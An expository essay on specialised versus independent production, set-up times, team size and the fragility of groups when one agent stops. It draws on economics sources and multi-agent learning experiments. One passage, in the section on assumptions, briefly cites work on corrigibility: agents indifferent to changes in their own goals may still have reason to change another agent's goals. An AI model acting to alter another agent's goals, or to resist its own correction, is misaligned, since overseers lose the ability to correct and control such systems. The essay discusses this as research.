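# Specialised and independent production among cooperating agents, and the cost of one agent's failure

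## Two agents, two parts and one product

The division of labour means splitting a job into tasks and having different workers do different tasks. The standard example is the pin factory that Adam Smith (1776) described in *Of the Causes of Improvement in the productive Powers of Labour*, the first book of *The Wealth of Nations*. Smith counted about eighteen operations in making a pin, from drawing out the wire to putting the pins into paper. He had seen a small workshop where ten men shared these operations, some doing two or three each, and together made upwards of 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. He was certain that if the same men had worked separately and without training in the trade, none could have made twenty pins in a day, and he thought it possible that none could have made even one.

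That comparison changes more than the division of work. Unlike the solitary pin-makers in Smith's comparison, the men in the workshop had also learned the trade, so the ratio of 240 to one does not measure the gain from dividing the work alone. Smith gave three causes for the gain: the dexterity of a worker who does one operation all day, the time saved by not switching between kinds of work, and the machines that people invent when their whole attention is on one simple operation.

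The saving of time is the easiest of these to isolate, and a product much simpler than a pin is enough to do it. The same example also shows a drawback that Smith's chapter does not weigh, which is that workers who each make one part of a product depend on one another. If the only man who points the wire stays at home, the other nine will soon be unable to finish any more pins, however hard they work.

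### The terms

An agent is whoever or whatever carries out the tasks, such as a worker, a firm, a robot or an AI system. A role is the set of tasks that one agent performs within a joint production process. It may include one task or several, as with the pin-makers who each performed two or three operations.

In specialised production, each agent makes only some of the parts, and the product needs parts from every agent. In independent production, each agent makes the whole product without the others. Smith's workshop used specialised production, while his untrained men working alone would have used independent production.

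A set-up is the time an agent loses when it starts on or switches to another kind of part. Smith's example is a country weaver who also keeps a small farm and loses a good deal of time going between the loom and the field. Even when both jobs are in the same building, he thought, a man "commonly saunters a little" when switching between them. A batch is the number of parts of the same kind that an agent makes in a row between set-ups.

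Tasks are complementary when each is worth little unless the others are also done. For example, a pointed wire without a head is worth little to someone who wants to buy pins.

Two quantities describe the trade-off. The specialisation gain is how much more the agents produce by specialising than by producing independently, when every agent works as planned. The single-failure loss is the share of planned output lost when exactly one agent stops or changes. If a group plans to make 100 products but delivers 75 because one agent stopped, its single-failure loss is 25%.

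### The example in numbers

Two agents have 240 minutes each. A product needs one part P and one part Q. Either part takes 5 minutes to make, and every set-up takes 10 minutes, including the first one of the day. Joining a P to a Q takes no time, and neither does handing a part to the other agent.

An independent agent works in cycles, running P first and then Q, so it needs two set-ups per cycle whatever the batch size. If it could finish one product with a Q and begin the next with another Q, it would avoid almost half of its set-ups. But in many jobs the second part has to fit the first, and a fixed order also simplifies the arithmetic.

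Suppose first that each independent agent makes one product at a time. Each cycle then takes 30 minutes: 10 to set up for P, 5 to make one P, 10 to set up for Q and 5 to make one Q. Eight cycles fill the 240 minutes, so each agent makes 8 products and the pair makes 16.

Now let each agent make 11 P in a row and then 11 Q. This cycle takes 10 + 55 + 10 + 55 = 130 minutes and leaves 110. A second cycle with batches of 9 takes 10 + 45 + 10 + 45 = 110 minutes, which uses up the day exactly. Each agent has made 20 products, so the pair has 40. (Two cycles of 10 would give the same total.)

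The largest batch that fits into the day is 22. One cycle takes 10 + 110 + 10 + 110 = 240 minutes, and each agent makes 22 products, for a total of 44.

Finally, suppose one agent makes only P and the other only Q. Each sets up once and has 230 minutes left, enough for 46 parts. Together they make 46 P and 46 Q, enough for 46 products.

| How the pair works | Set-ups, both agents | Minutes in set-up, both agents | Products | Minute of first finished product |
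|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, one product at a time | 32 | 320 | 16 | 30 |
| Independent, batches of 11 then 9 | 8 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Independent, one batch of 22 | 4 | 40 | 44 | 135 |
| Specialised, one agent on P and one on Q | 2 | 20 | 46 | 15 |

The two agents have 480 minutes between them, and each product takes 10 minutes to make, excluding set-ups, so they could make 48 products if they did no set-ups. Each set-up takes 10 minutes, the time needed to make one product. Output in each of these four plans is therefore 48 − S, where S is the total number of set-ups the two agents carry out.

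### What the batches do and what the roles do

Switching from making one product at a time to specialised production raises output from 16 products to 46. Two agents who each make whole products, but make all their P in one batch and all their Q in another, reach 44. Large batches therefore account for 28 of the 30 extra products, and specialised roles add the other two.

The specialisation gain is thus 30, 6 or 2 products, depending on which independent plan is the baseline. The specialists work the same way in all three comparisons. A claim that specialising nearly triples output, or adds under 5%, means little unless one knows how the independent agents were working. Smith's example of the pin-makers has the same problem on a larger scale.

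In terms of set-ups, a role is the longest possible batch, because the specialist sets up once and never switches. An independent agent with one long batch per part sets up twice. Specialising therefore saves each agent one set-up, however long the day is. With 480 minutes per agent instead of 240, the independent pair makes 92 products and the specialised pair makes 94, so the gap is still two products.

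The economist Stephen Marglin made this objection to Smith in 1974, in a passage quoted in Tinel's *Why and How Do Capitalists Divide Labour?* (2013). Marglin argued that to save the time lost between tasks, a worker need only stay with one activity until the set-up is an insignificant share of the working time, which might take days at a stretch but not a lifetime. One person can therefore do all the tasks and still save the time, by separating them and doing each for long enough.

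Not all historians have accepted this. Berg (1988), in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, reviews the dispute between Marglin and the economic historian David Landes, and agrees with Landes that set-up costs mattered. The example is consistent with that view too, because the size of the gap depends on how long a set-up takes compared with making a part. If a set-up takes 60 minutes instead of 10, an independent agent making one batch of each part spends 120 of its 240 minutes setting up and makes 12 products, so the pair makes 24. Each specialist sets up once and has 180 minutes left to make 36 parts, so the pair makes 36 products, 50% more than independent agents can make with the best use of batches.

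Long batches also require storage for 22 loose P and customers who do not mind waiting, since the first finished product appears only at minute 135. The specialised pair finishes its first product at minute 15 and another every five minutes after that. Where storage is short or buyers are impatient, the realistic independent plan may be closer to the one that yields 16, which would make the case for roles much stronger than Marglin's argument suggests.

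Berg recounts that John Stuart Mill rejected Smith's argument about saving time on different grounds, crediting artisans who perform many operations with many tools with higher skill and productivity. In the example, agents used to switching might likewise do it quickly, with set-ups of one minute instead of ten. An independent agent making one product at a time would then need only 12 minutes for each, and the pair would make 40 in the day without batching. Specialists would make 47. The agents can therefore recover most of the lost time without specialising, either by switching less often or by switching faster.

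Considering set-up time alone, Marglin's point holds whenever set-ups are short compared with the working day and parts can be stored until they are needed. The example does not show that roles are unnecessary, because it leaves out practice, and agents who do one thing all day may get faster at it.

### Independence is not the same as unrelated failure

Independent production means only that neither agent needs the other's parts. It does not imply independence in the probabilistic sense, so the two agents may still be likely to fail on the same day.

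Two agents that each make whole products may still draw on the same power line, follow the same faulty instructions or, if they are AI systems, run on the same underlying model. One fault in what they share then stops both, which is called a common-cause failure. Suppose each agent has a one in ten chance of failing on a given day. If the causes are unrelated, both fail on one day in a hundred. If a single shared cause accounts for every failure, both fail on one day in ten, even though the work is divided in the same way.

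Agents whose failures are unrelated can still depend completely on each other for production. A specialist on P and a specialist on Q may share no fault that could stop them both, yet if either fails before work begins, the pair can't make a single product. Anyone who wants a group to survive the loss of a member has to check for shared faults and dependent production separately, because a shared fault can still stop agents that each do the whole job, and removing such faults doesn't supply the part a failed specialist would have made.

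### A role is not a rank

An agent's role determines which tasks it performs, and its rank determines who may give it orders and whom it may order. In the example, one agent makes P, the other makes Q, and neither commands the other. If both instead made whole products under an overseer who set their hours, the overseer would outrank them, but the work would not be divided into P and Q.

History tends to mix the two, and Marglin thought this was no accident. As Tinel puts it, Marglin asked why some people specialise in directing and others in carrying out directions. He looked at the putting-out system, in which a merchant gave work to people who did it at home. Marglin argued that by assigning each worker one stage, the merchant made himself the only person who could put the stages together and sell the result. On this account, roles were a means of creating rank and had no technical advantage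 of their own. Tinel objects that this gets the order of events wrong, because craftsmen at first knew how to make the whole article and lost that knowledge only after capitalists had divided the work. He thinks they more likely submitted because they had no other way to make a living.

If Tinel is right, command rested on who owned the means of production, and the division of tasks came afterwards. Berg also gives examples in which one could not tell from the tasks men performed who was whose master. A journeyman in the Sheffield trades might be an outworker or a pieceworker and yet have his own tools and forge. A small master in Birmingham counted as independent while working fairly regularly for one particular customer.

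### What the example takes for granted

The totals of 16, 40, 44 and 46 depend on four assumptions, and we can learn little about real groups from the example until we relax all four.

Both agents are equally good at both parts, and neither learns from the work. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, also begin with intrinsically identical workers, on the view that specialising produces most of the differences between people's skills. In their model, though, a specialist spends time learning a narrower set of tasks and becomes more productive than a generalist. The two agents here also cost the same, which rules out a saving that Charles Babbage described in the 1830s, in which an employer divides the work so as to buy exactly the amount of skill or strength that each process requires. Berg quotes an account of button-making in Birmingham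 in the 1760s in which a man worked the stamping engine while a child, paid a small fraction of his wage, placed and removed the buttons. The man stamped at least twice as many as he could have alone. That may be no gain per worker, but the employer still saved a good deal of money.

P and Q are also perfect complements. The number of products equals the number of P or the number of Q, whichever is smaller, so 46 P and 40 Q make 40 products and leave six P over. Becker and Murphy use the same rule for a continuous range of tasks, where total output equals the output of the task on which the team has produced least. They add that much weaker assumptions would lead to similar results about the division of labour. This applies to the gain from specialisation but not to the loss from an agent's failure, because the Q-maker's failure is far less serious if somebody will buy a leftover P or another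 agent can finish it.

The example assumes that the agents know the plan and keep to it. A batch of 22 is the best choice for an independent agent only because the agent knows it will have the full 240 minutes. The specialists rely on each other to make the right part at the right pace, and the example assumes that this involves no coordination costs. Becker and Murphy expect such costs to rise with the number of specialists, partly because poor coordination or misleading information then has more chances to halt production.

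Last, both agents want as many finished products as possible. Becker and Murphy warn that their word "team" does not imply a shared goal, since it covers people with conflicting interests who perform different tasks for one product. An agent's goal may change during the work, or someone may change it deliberately. The Alignment Forum post *Indifference: multiple changes, multiple agents* describes designs in which an agent neither resists such a change nor tries to cause it. It also shows that two agents can each be indifferent to changes in their own goals and still have a reason to change the other's.

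## Why specialised roles and large batches raise output

In the two-agent example, long batches accounted for most of the gain, and specialised roles added only two products. That result depends on the agents never improving with practice, being equally good at both parts, and always having room and equipment to work side by side. Without those conditions, specialised roles can add much more output, and sometimes they reduce it.

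### Spreading a set-up over a batch

Suppose that a part takes t minutes to make and a set-up takes s minutes. A batch of b parts takes s + bt minutes, so each part takes

t + s/b

minutes. The making time t is the same for every batch size. Only the set-up time per part shrinks, and it shrinks quickly at first and then hardly at all. With t = 5 and s = 10, as in the example:

| Parts in the batch | Minutes per part |
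|---|---|
| 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 22 | 5.45 |
| 46 | 5.22 |

Making two parts in a row instead of one saves five minutes per part. Increasing the batch from 22 parts, for an independent agent with one long batch, to 46, for a specialist, saves only about 14 seconds per part. Adding one more part to a batch of b saves s/(b(b + 1)) minutes per part, so the saving falls roughly with the square of the batch size. The time per part never drops below five minutes, however large the batch.

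The batch size an agent needs depends on the ratio of set-up time, s, to the time it takes to make one part, t. To keep set-up time to at most a tenth of making time, each batch must have at least 10s/t parts. That is 20 parts in the example, 120 if a set-up takes an hour, and two if it takes a minute.

### The case for small batches

In single-piece flow, each product goes through all its steps before the next one starts. Its advocates care most about how soon a producer discovers a fault. Often nobody can tell whether a part is good until it is in a finished product, and a large batch delays that discovery.

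Suppose the instructions for P contain a mistake that shows only when someone joins a P to a Q. The agents then correct the instructions, throw away what they have made, set up again and continue in the same way for the rest of the day.

| How the pair works | Minute when the mistake comes to light | Products on a day without a mistake | Products on a day with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, one product at a time | 30 | 16 | 14 |
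| Independent, one batch of 22 | 135 | 44 | 16 |
| Independent, one trial product, then one large batch | 30 | 40 | 38 |
| Specialised, handing over each part as it is made | 15 | 46 | 43 |

The agents with the large batch lose 28 of their 44 products to the mistake. They still finish more than the agents who make one product at a time, because those agents lose more output to ten-minute set-ups than anyone loses to the mistake. If set-ups take one minute, the agents making one product at a time do better on the bad day, finishing 38 products against 22 for those with one large batch, though they still finish fewer on a good day, 40 against 46. So the argument for small batches holds where set-ups are short, and someone who wants to make one product at a time has to shorten the set-ups first.

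With ten-minute set-ups, making a single trial product first is a better compromise. The pair loses four products on a good day but saves 22 on a bad one, so the trial raises average output if mistakes turn up on more than about 15% of days. An initial trial doesn't help if a tool goes blunt in the middle of the batch. To catch that, the agent needs further trials during the day, each of which requires more set-ups.

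The specialists find the mistake earliest, although they have the longest batches, because an agent can make many parts between set-ups and still hand them over in small numbers. If the P-maker held its parts until the evening, the pair would lose the whole day's work. A long chain of roles also delays finding a mistake. With ten specialists in a row, each taking five minutes, the first product appears at minute 60, by which time the first specialist has made ten parts.

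### Practice, effort and ability

If specialists get faster with practice, so that each needs four minutes a part instead of five, each makes 57 parts in the 230 minutes left after the set-up. The pair's total rises from 46 products to 57, and its lead over the best independent plan grows from two products to 13. Both specialists have to improve, because if only the P-maker gets faster, the pair still makes 46 products and the extra P are left over.

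But independent agents practise too, at about half the rate, since each makes 22 of each part a day. If an agent's time per part falls to four minutes after a few hundred of that part and then stops improving, the independent agents will reach that speed after roughly twice as many days. From then on they make 27 products each a day, or 54 together, and the specialists' lead falls to three. Practice gives specialists a lasting advantage only if there is always more to learn, or if agents lose skills they use less often.

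There is evidence of such an advantage in real work, although it is hard to say how long it lasts. *A Matter of Balance* analysed 5,711 maintenance tasks that 88 people carried out in an offshore software support operation, and found that people were more productive when they specialised. It also found that variety, which earlier researchers had credited with helping people learn, had a nonlinear effect, and that too much of it could hinder learning.

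Specialisation can also make workers faster without any learning. *Automation Enables Specialization* reports a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally both scan goods and collect payment. The experimenters rotated cashiers between this job and a scanning-only job, in which scanning productivity was more than 10% higher. Neither learning nor a different mix of customers explained the increase. In the ordinary job, cashiers who scanned faster took longer to collect payment, which suggests that effort on one task made effort on the other harder. Cashiers who only scan can put the effort they would have saved for collecting payment into scanning.

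Agents may also differ from the start. Suppose one agent makes a P in four minutes and a Q in six, while the other takes six minutes for a P and four for a Q. Working independently, they still make 22 products each, or 44 in total. If each takes the part it makes faster, they make 57 together, as many as the practised specialists. If each is assigned the part it makes more slowly, they make 38, six fewer than when working independently.

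We therefore can't tell from the output of 57 whether the roles made the agents fast or the agents took roles they were already fast at. The difference matters when a vacant role has to be filled, because another agent can, given time, acquire a skill that came from practice but may never match a talent.

### Investing in skill

Becker and Murphy's model centres on skills that workers acquire deliberately. It gives a reason why specialists should keep their advantage and a reason to stop specialising at some point.

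Their product needs every task in a continuous range, which one can picture as all the points on a line from 0 to 1. A worker who has T hours for a task spends L of them learning it and the other T − L doing it. Output per working hour is d × H^γ × L^θ, where H is the worker's general knowledge, d is a constant, and γ and θ are positive numbers that measure how much general knowledge and learning time help. Output on the task is then

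d × H^γ × L^θ × (T − L).

A little more time spent learning raises hourly output at the proportional rate θ/L and reduces working time at the proportional rate 1/(T − L). Output is highest when these rates are equal, which happens when the worker spends a share θ/(1 + θ) of the time on learning. Output is then A × H^γ × T^(1+θ), where A combines the constants. Doubling the time spent on a task therefore more than doubles output, because the worker works twice as long and is also better at the task.

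In a team of n identical workers, each takes 1/n of the tasks and can give each task n times as much time as a lone worker could. The team's output is A × H^γ × n^(1+θ), and dividing by n gives the output per head:

A × H^γ × n^θ.

If θ is 0.25, each worker spends a fifth of their time learning. Starting from a lone worker, each doubling of the team raises output per head by 19%, so a team of 16 produces twice as much per head as a lone worker.

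This gain differs from the gain from saving set-ups, which could never take the two agents in the example past 48 products. Becker and Murphy's model has no such ceiling, because a worker who uses a skill all day has reason to learn it more thoroughly than one who uses it for an hour. The model also implies extreme dependence, since specialists spend no time learning their colleagues' tasks, and with L = 0 their output on those tasks is zero.

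### What stops the division of labour

If working together had no cost, the best team in this model would include everyone in the market. Becker and Murphy argue that the cost of coordinating specialists is usually what limits the division of labour, whereas Smith thought the main limit was the size of the market.

Becker and Murphy include shirking, hold-up, and breakdowns in supply and communication in the cost of coordination. People in a larger team have more reason to shirk because each receives a smaller share of what their effort produces. Suppose some extra effort costs a worker the equivalent of one product and adds four to the team's output, which the members divide equally. The worker gets back two products in a team of two, and so makes the effort, but gets back only half a product in a team of eight, and so doesn't. Hold-up, in which a member uses the others' dependence to demand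 a larger share, also grows with the number of members whose tasks are complementary. Becker and Murphy expect coordination to cost less where people trust one another, courts enforce contracts, and laws are stable.

The best team size is the one at which the extra output per head from one more member equals the extra coordination cost per head. For their later calculations Becker and Murphy let the cost per head be λ × n^β, with β larger than θ, so that the cost eventually grows faster than the gain. Setting the two marginal effects equal gives

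n* = (θ × A × H^γ / (β × λ))^(1/(β − θ)).

As an example, suppose a lone worker's output before coordination costs is 1, and that θ = 0.25, β = 1 and λ = 1/32.

| Team size | Output per head | Coordination cost per head | Net output per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 0.06 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.43 |
| 16 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 32 | 2.38 | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| 64 | 2.83 | 2.00 | 0.83 |

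The best team has 16 members. Doubling λ would cut this to about six, while doubling A × H^γ, for example through greater general knowledge, would raise it to about 40. Becker and Murphy think that the growth of knowledge explains much of the history of specialisation. They estimate that probably no more than 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, while more than 75% of American physicians were specialists when they wrote.

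Net output changes little near the best team size. In a team of eight, each member covers twice as many tasks as in the team of 16, and net output per head is less than 5% lower. The percentage depends on the numbers used, but a small move away from any smooth maximum reduces output only slightly. A group that starts near the optimum and has another reason to specialise less can therefore do so with little loss of output.

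To support their view, Becker and Murphy note that most paediatricians in a city don't specialise in one childhood disease. They would learn more about it if they did, but parents often don't know what is wrong with a child and would have to see several doctors. Specialists do exist for childhood liver disease and cancer, which take a great deal of knowledge to detect and treat. Becker and Murphy's other example is historians, who could each study just a few years but would then have to check constantly with colleagues who worked on the years before and after. Specialising in longer, more self-contained periods requires less of this checking. The boundaries between roles therefore matter as well as the number of roles.

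Becker and Murphy's argument against Smith rests partly on his own example of the pin factory. England had several pin factories, and they argue that these would have merged and divided the work more finely if the gains had exceeded the costs. They admit that the factories may have made pins of different quality or supplied separate local markets, although pins were cheap to ship. Their stronger evidence is that a large city has many paediatricians or copy editors with nearly the same skills, even though the market is large enough for each to specialise further.

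### When agents would get in each other's way

So far, any number of agents could make P at the same time. Suppose instead that there is only one bench for P and one for Q. The independent agents now have to take turns, and since each makes its P before its Q, one of them has to wait at the start. They can make at most 30 products, for instance by working in batches of ten, with one agent at the P bench while the other is at the Q bench. The specialists never need each other's bench and still make 46. Their lead grows from two products to 16, although nobody's skill or set-up time has changed.

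*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* observes that the field still lacks a principled explanation of when a team of diverse specialists outperforms one of identical agents. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, offer one for cases like the shared bench. They begin from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing for how much faster a job runs when several processors share it. If the extra processors speed up a fraction f of the job by a factor k and leave the rest as it was, the whole job runs

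1/((1 − f) + f/k)

times as fast. When a second processor doubles the speed of half the job, the whole job runs 1.33 times as fast. Even with a thousand processors it can't run twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as ever.

Mieczkowski and colleagues calculate the speedup from extra agents separately for each subtask of a job. Two agents do a subtask twice as fast as one if both can work on it at once, but no faster if a narrow passage or a lack of equipment means only one can. For example, a soup might spend half its total time cooking in a pot and the other half on subtasks that two cooks can do at once. With one pot, adding a second cook who also makes whole soups makes the work 1.33 times as fast, and the two would do better to divide the subtasks. With two pots, the work is twice as fast, and generalists do at least as well as specialists because they never wait for each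 other.

The formula assumes that agents lose nothing by switching between subtasks, and the model treats them as equally capable. The prediction that generalists keep up therefore holds only if there is enough space and equipment for everyone, agents lose little by switching, and practice gives no advantage. The two-agent example is consistent with this, since the independent and specialised pairs both make 48 products when each agent has a bench of each kind and there are no set-ups.

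### Three experiments in a simulated kitchen

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the prediction in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two agents earn a shared reward for delivering soups. The agents learned by trial and error guided by rewards (reinforcement learning), and they received no reward specifically for taking roles. The researchers measured specialisation by comparing how often each agent performed seven actions, such as picking up onions or serving soup. The score is 0 if both agents perform the same actions in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no action in common.

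The first experiment covered 3,200 kitchens, which differed in layout, equipment and recipe. The researchers trained a pair of cooks five times in each kitchen and kept the run with the highest reward. About 75% of these pairs scored 0.5 or more, and nearly half scored above 0.9. The average score was 0.77 with one pot and 0.57 with two. It also rose from 0.61 in kitchens with few narrow passages to 0.86 in those with the most. Extra bowls or serving stations made no significant difference, presumably because a shortage of them seldom slowed the cooks.

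Across kitchens, specialisation fell as predicted parallelisability rose, as expected, with a moderate correlation of −0.486. A classifier using the prediction put 74.2% of cases on the right side of 0.5, but always guessing "specialist" would have been right about as often. Larger kitchens also produced more specialisation, even after the researchers allowed for equipment and bottlenecks.

The second experiment removed that complication by using only five-by-five grids. It had six layouts, one or two pots, four arrangements of the equipment and three recipes, with ten training runs for each combination. The correlation strengthened to −0.667. Pairs with one pot averaged 0.68 for specialisation, and pairs with two averaged 0.28. The classifier was right in 90.9% of test cases, which is much better than guessing, since only 58% of pairs were specialists. However, the reported accuracy and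 precision match what a test set of eleven cases with one error would give.

In the third experiment (280 runs), the researchers enlarged the kitchen in seven steps without changing the best way to cook in it. For the three-onion soup, the best strategy was for both agents to do everything. In the condition where larger kitchens also gave the agents more to explore, the average specialisation score rose from 0.31 in the smallest kitchen to 0.75 in the largest, while the average reward fell from 13.7 to 6.7. The agents had settled into roles because roles were easier to learn, and they delivered fewer soups. With the one-onion soup, larger kitchens had no reliable effect on the reward.

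This also affects how to interpret the first two experiments, which record the strategy agents found but don't compare the same pair's output with and without roles in the same kitchen. The effect of a second pot is strong evidence that sharing equipment leads agents to adopt roles. But a group that has divided its work into roles may have stopped looking for a better strategy.

### Uneven work

Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out generalists who switch roles instead of each making whole products alone. Such agents are useful when the work varies from day to day, which is another reason people who favour single-piece flow are wary of narrow roles.

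If the two agents each have a bench of each kind, but for one day each P takes ten minutes instead of five, the P-maker finishes 23 parts and the Q-maker 46. Half of the Qs have no matching P, so the specialists make 23 products. Two independent agents, who divide their own time between the parts, make 14 each, or 28 in total. The most the pair can make is 30, which requires the Q-maker to stop after 30 Qs, set up for P and make seven Ps. Specialised roles therefore still raise output on such a day, provided that the Q-maker is able and willing to switch parts.

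In *Too Many Specialists*, Panny, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026) simulated cooks who followed fixed rules and differed in their willingness to work outside their expertise. When every cook refused such work, the team completed significantly fewer meals, because a cook who would only grill stood idle while others needed help. The loss was smaller when the specialists also actively sought out others to work with, because they found suitable tasks earlier.

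## What is lost when one agent stops

A specialised group can lose far more when one member stops altogether than when a cook refuses some of the work but still does the rest.

A group is fragile if its single-failure loss is large, but it can still lose less over time than a less fragile group if its agents fail less often. If one of two specialists is absent one day in 500, and the pair makes nothing that day, the pair loses 46 products in 500 days. If one of two independent agents with one long batch each is absent one day in ten, their pair loses 22 products each time, or 1,100 in 500 days.

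Fragility is also different from low output. The independent agents who make one product at a time have the lowest output in the example, but they never lose more than half of it when one agent is absent.

Adding members makes a group less fragile only if those who remain can finish products without the one who has gone. If ten trained pin-makers each make whole pins, one man's absence reduces the day's output by a tenth, and with twenty men the loss is a twentieth. If each man performs a different operation, one absence can mean that no pins are finished, however many men there are.

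### Three premises

The argument that specialised production is fragile depends on three premises. First, the agents' roles are complementary, so the other parts are worth little without the missing one. Second, no other agent can take over the role in time. Third, the group doesn't have enough of the missing part in stock to cover the gap. If all three hold, the group can finish only as many products as the stopped agent has already supplied parts for.

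All three are claims about a particular job, and any of them may be false. For example, the roles are not complementary if customers will buy a loose P or a loose Q for half the price of a finished product. If the P-maker then stays away, the Q-maker still makes 46 Q, which are worth as much as 23 products. The pair loses 50%, the same as two independent agents when one stays away, so specialists who don't need each other's parts are no more fragile than independent agents.

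If somebody else can fill the role, the loss depends on how long that takes. A replacement P-maker who arrives r minutes into the day and needs the usual ten minutes to set up makes 46 − r/5 parts by the evening, so the pair loses one product for every five minutes the role is vacant. A replacement who arrives at minute 60 makes 34 parts, and the pair loses 12 products, or 26%.

The share of output lost also depends on the period measured. With a one-day vacancy, the pair loses all of that day's output, but only 0.4% of its output over a year of 250 working days. The daily figure matters to a group with a deadline that night, while the annual figure is closer to what most firms care about.

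A reserve stock of K parts saves one product for each part, until the gap is covered. The pair then loses r/5 − K products, or none if K is at least r/5. With 12 spare P and a replacement at minute 60, it makes all 46 products, because the stock runs out just as the replacement finishes setting up. Neither would have been enough alone. (Keeping a stock has a cost, and so does teaching the Q-maker to make P as a fallback ability.)

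### The example after a stop

Suppose all three premises hold. One agent stops for the rest of the day, nobody replaces it, and the other agent carries on with its own plan. The table shows how many products the pair finishes. In the last column, the agent stops at a random minute of the day, with every minute equally likely.

| How the pair works | No stop | Stop at the start | Stop at minute 120 | Average over all stopping times |
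|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, one product at a time | 16 | 8 | 12 | 11.5 |
| Independent, batches of 11 then 9 | 40 | 20 | 29 | 26.9 |
| Independent, one batch of 22 | 44 | 22 | 22 | 26.8 |
| Specialised, one agent on P and one on Q | 46 | 0 | 22 | 21.6 |

If one agent stops at the start, every independent pair loses half its output and the specialists lose all of theirs. If the agent stops at minute 120, the share of output lost differs among the independent pairs.

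If an agent that makes one product at a time stops at minute 120, it has just finished its fourth. The other agent makes eight, so the pair makes 12. If the agents instead work in batches of 11 and then 9, the agent that stops has finished 11 P at minute 65, been ready to make Q at minute 75, and made nine Q by minute 120. It leaves nine finished products and two loose P. The other agent makes 20 products, so the pair makes 29.

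The agent with one long batch has spent ten minutes setting up and 110 minutes making P. It leaves 22 P and no finished products, so the pair finishes no more than if this agent had never worked. Independence protects the other agent's output but not the work that the stopped agent has already put into unfinished stock. The longer the batch, the more unfinished stock there is.

The specialists also end with 22 products, but for almost the opposite reason. Every part the stopped agent made in the morning goes into a product, but the 24 parts the remaining specialist makes in the afternoon are unusable. Stopping as well would save the material but wouldn't add any products.

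The 22 loose P can still be useful if they keep overnight. If the first agent is still missing the next day, the second can use them up by making only 11 more P and then 33 Q, which takes 10 + 55 + 10 + 165 = 240 minutes. It finishes 33 products instead of its usual 22, which recovers half of what the pair lost. Food, or a part made for a particular customer, may be worthless by then.

When one agent stops, the average loss is 28% for the pair that makes one product at a time, 33% for the pair that works in two batches, 39% for the pair that works in one batch, and 53% for the specialists. On a day with a stop, the two batch plans each finish about 27 products, so working in one batch no longer yields the four more products than two batches that it normally does.

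These percentages compare each pair with its own plan, so a more fragile pair can still finish more products than a less fragile one. After a stop at minute 120, the specialists finish 22 products, while the pair that makes one at a time finishes 12, or 16 if nobody stops. The specialists also finish 16 if both of them work until minute 90. Someone who cares about the number of products would therefore choose the specialists over that pair, unless stops usually come early in the day, but would choose either of the two larger-batch plans over the specialists.

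### When a product can do with less of one part

So far a product has needed exactly one P and one Q, or else customers have bought the parts separately. Many jobs lie in between. A cook who runs short of onions can make a soup with fewer of them, and it will be a worse soup but still worth something. Economists often describe such cases by a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

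Y = (½ × P^ρ + ½ × Q^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Y is output, measured in products of the usual quality. The elasticity σ measures how easily more of one part makes up for less of the other. As σ approaches zero, output approaches the smaller of P and Q, as in the original example. As σ grows without limit, output approaches the plain average of the two.

If one specialist stops at minute 120, the specialists end with 22 P and 46 Q. With an elasticity σ of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 2/(1/22 + 1/46), or about 29.8. The results for other elasticities follow, with those for a stop at the start for comparison.

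| Elasticity σ | Output, stop at minute 120 | Share lost | Output, stop at the start | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.0 | 52% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 29.8 | 35% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 31.8 | 31% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 32.9 | 28% | 11.5 | 75% |
| No limit | 34.0 | 26% | 23.0 | 50% |

A limited ability to substitute the other part for P can help a group cope quite well with a shortage of P, but not with a complete loss of it. When the specialists have some P, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 saves almost eight of the 24 missing products, and perfect substitution would save only 12. When they have no P, an elasticity of 0.5 saves none, because at any elasticity up to 1 the product requires both parts.

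The planned output is 46 at every elasticity because the specialists plan equal numbers of P and Q. The specialisation gain is therefore the same in every row, but the single-failure loss varies by a factor of two, so a group's output when every agent is working does not predict how much it will lose when one stops.

### How soon somebody fills a vacant role

It is hard to tell from ordinary departures whether real roles meet the premises, because a fall in output may have caused the departure rather than resulted from it. Workers leave firms that are doing badly, and suppliers cut production when their customers buy less. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to a group's performance removes one of its members. Unexpected deaths and natural disasters come close to this.

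Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, used German social security records to study about 34,000 deaths of workers in small firms, which had 14 employees on average. They included only full-time workers under 65 who had not been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years, so the firms probably had little warning. They matched each worker who died with a living one of the same age and sex, and with similar education and pay, in a firm of the same size where nobody had died that year, then compared what happened in the two firms.

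At the first count after the death, about six months later on average, the firms had 0.34 fewer employees than the comparison firms. The death alone would have left a gap of 0.87 workers, rather than one, because some of the matched workers soon left the comparison firms too. The firms had therefore already made up about 60% of the gap. A year later they were short by 0.12 workers, and after that Jäger and colleagues found no clear difference.

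A new hire may not fully fill the role, since they may be slower or need training. Jäger and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the pay of the remaining workers. After a colleague died, these workers' earnings rose by about 0.6% in the first year, and they became slightly more likely to stay with the firm. Over five years they together earned about €4,200 extra, or 13% of what the dead colleague had earned in a year. A firm that could immediately hire somebody just as good at the going wage would have had no reason to pay its other workers more.

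Jäger and colleagues used these raises to estimate the cost of replacing a worker, with a model in which a firm pays more to keep workers who would be expensive to replace. Their estimates range from 65% to 278% of the dead worker's annual salary, depending on the model and on whether some of the extra earnings came from longer hours. Surveys of what firms spend on recruiting and training usually give about one month's pay. Even the lowest estimate, which allows for longer hours, is several times that.

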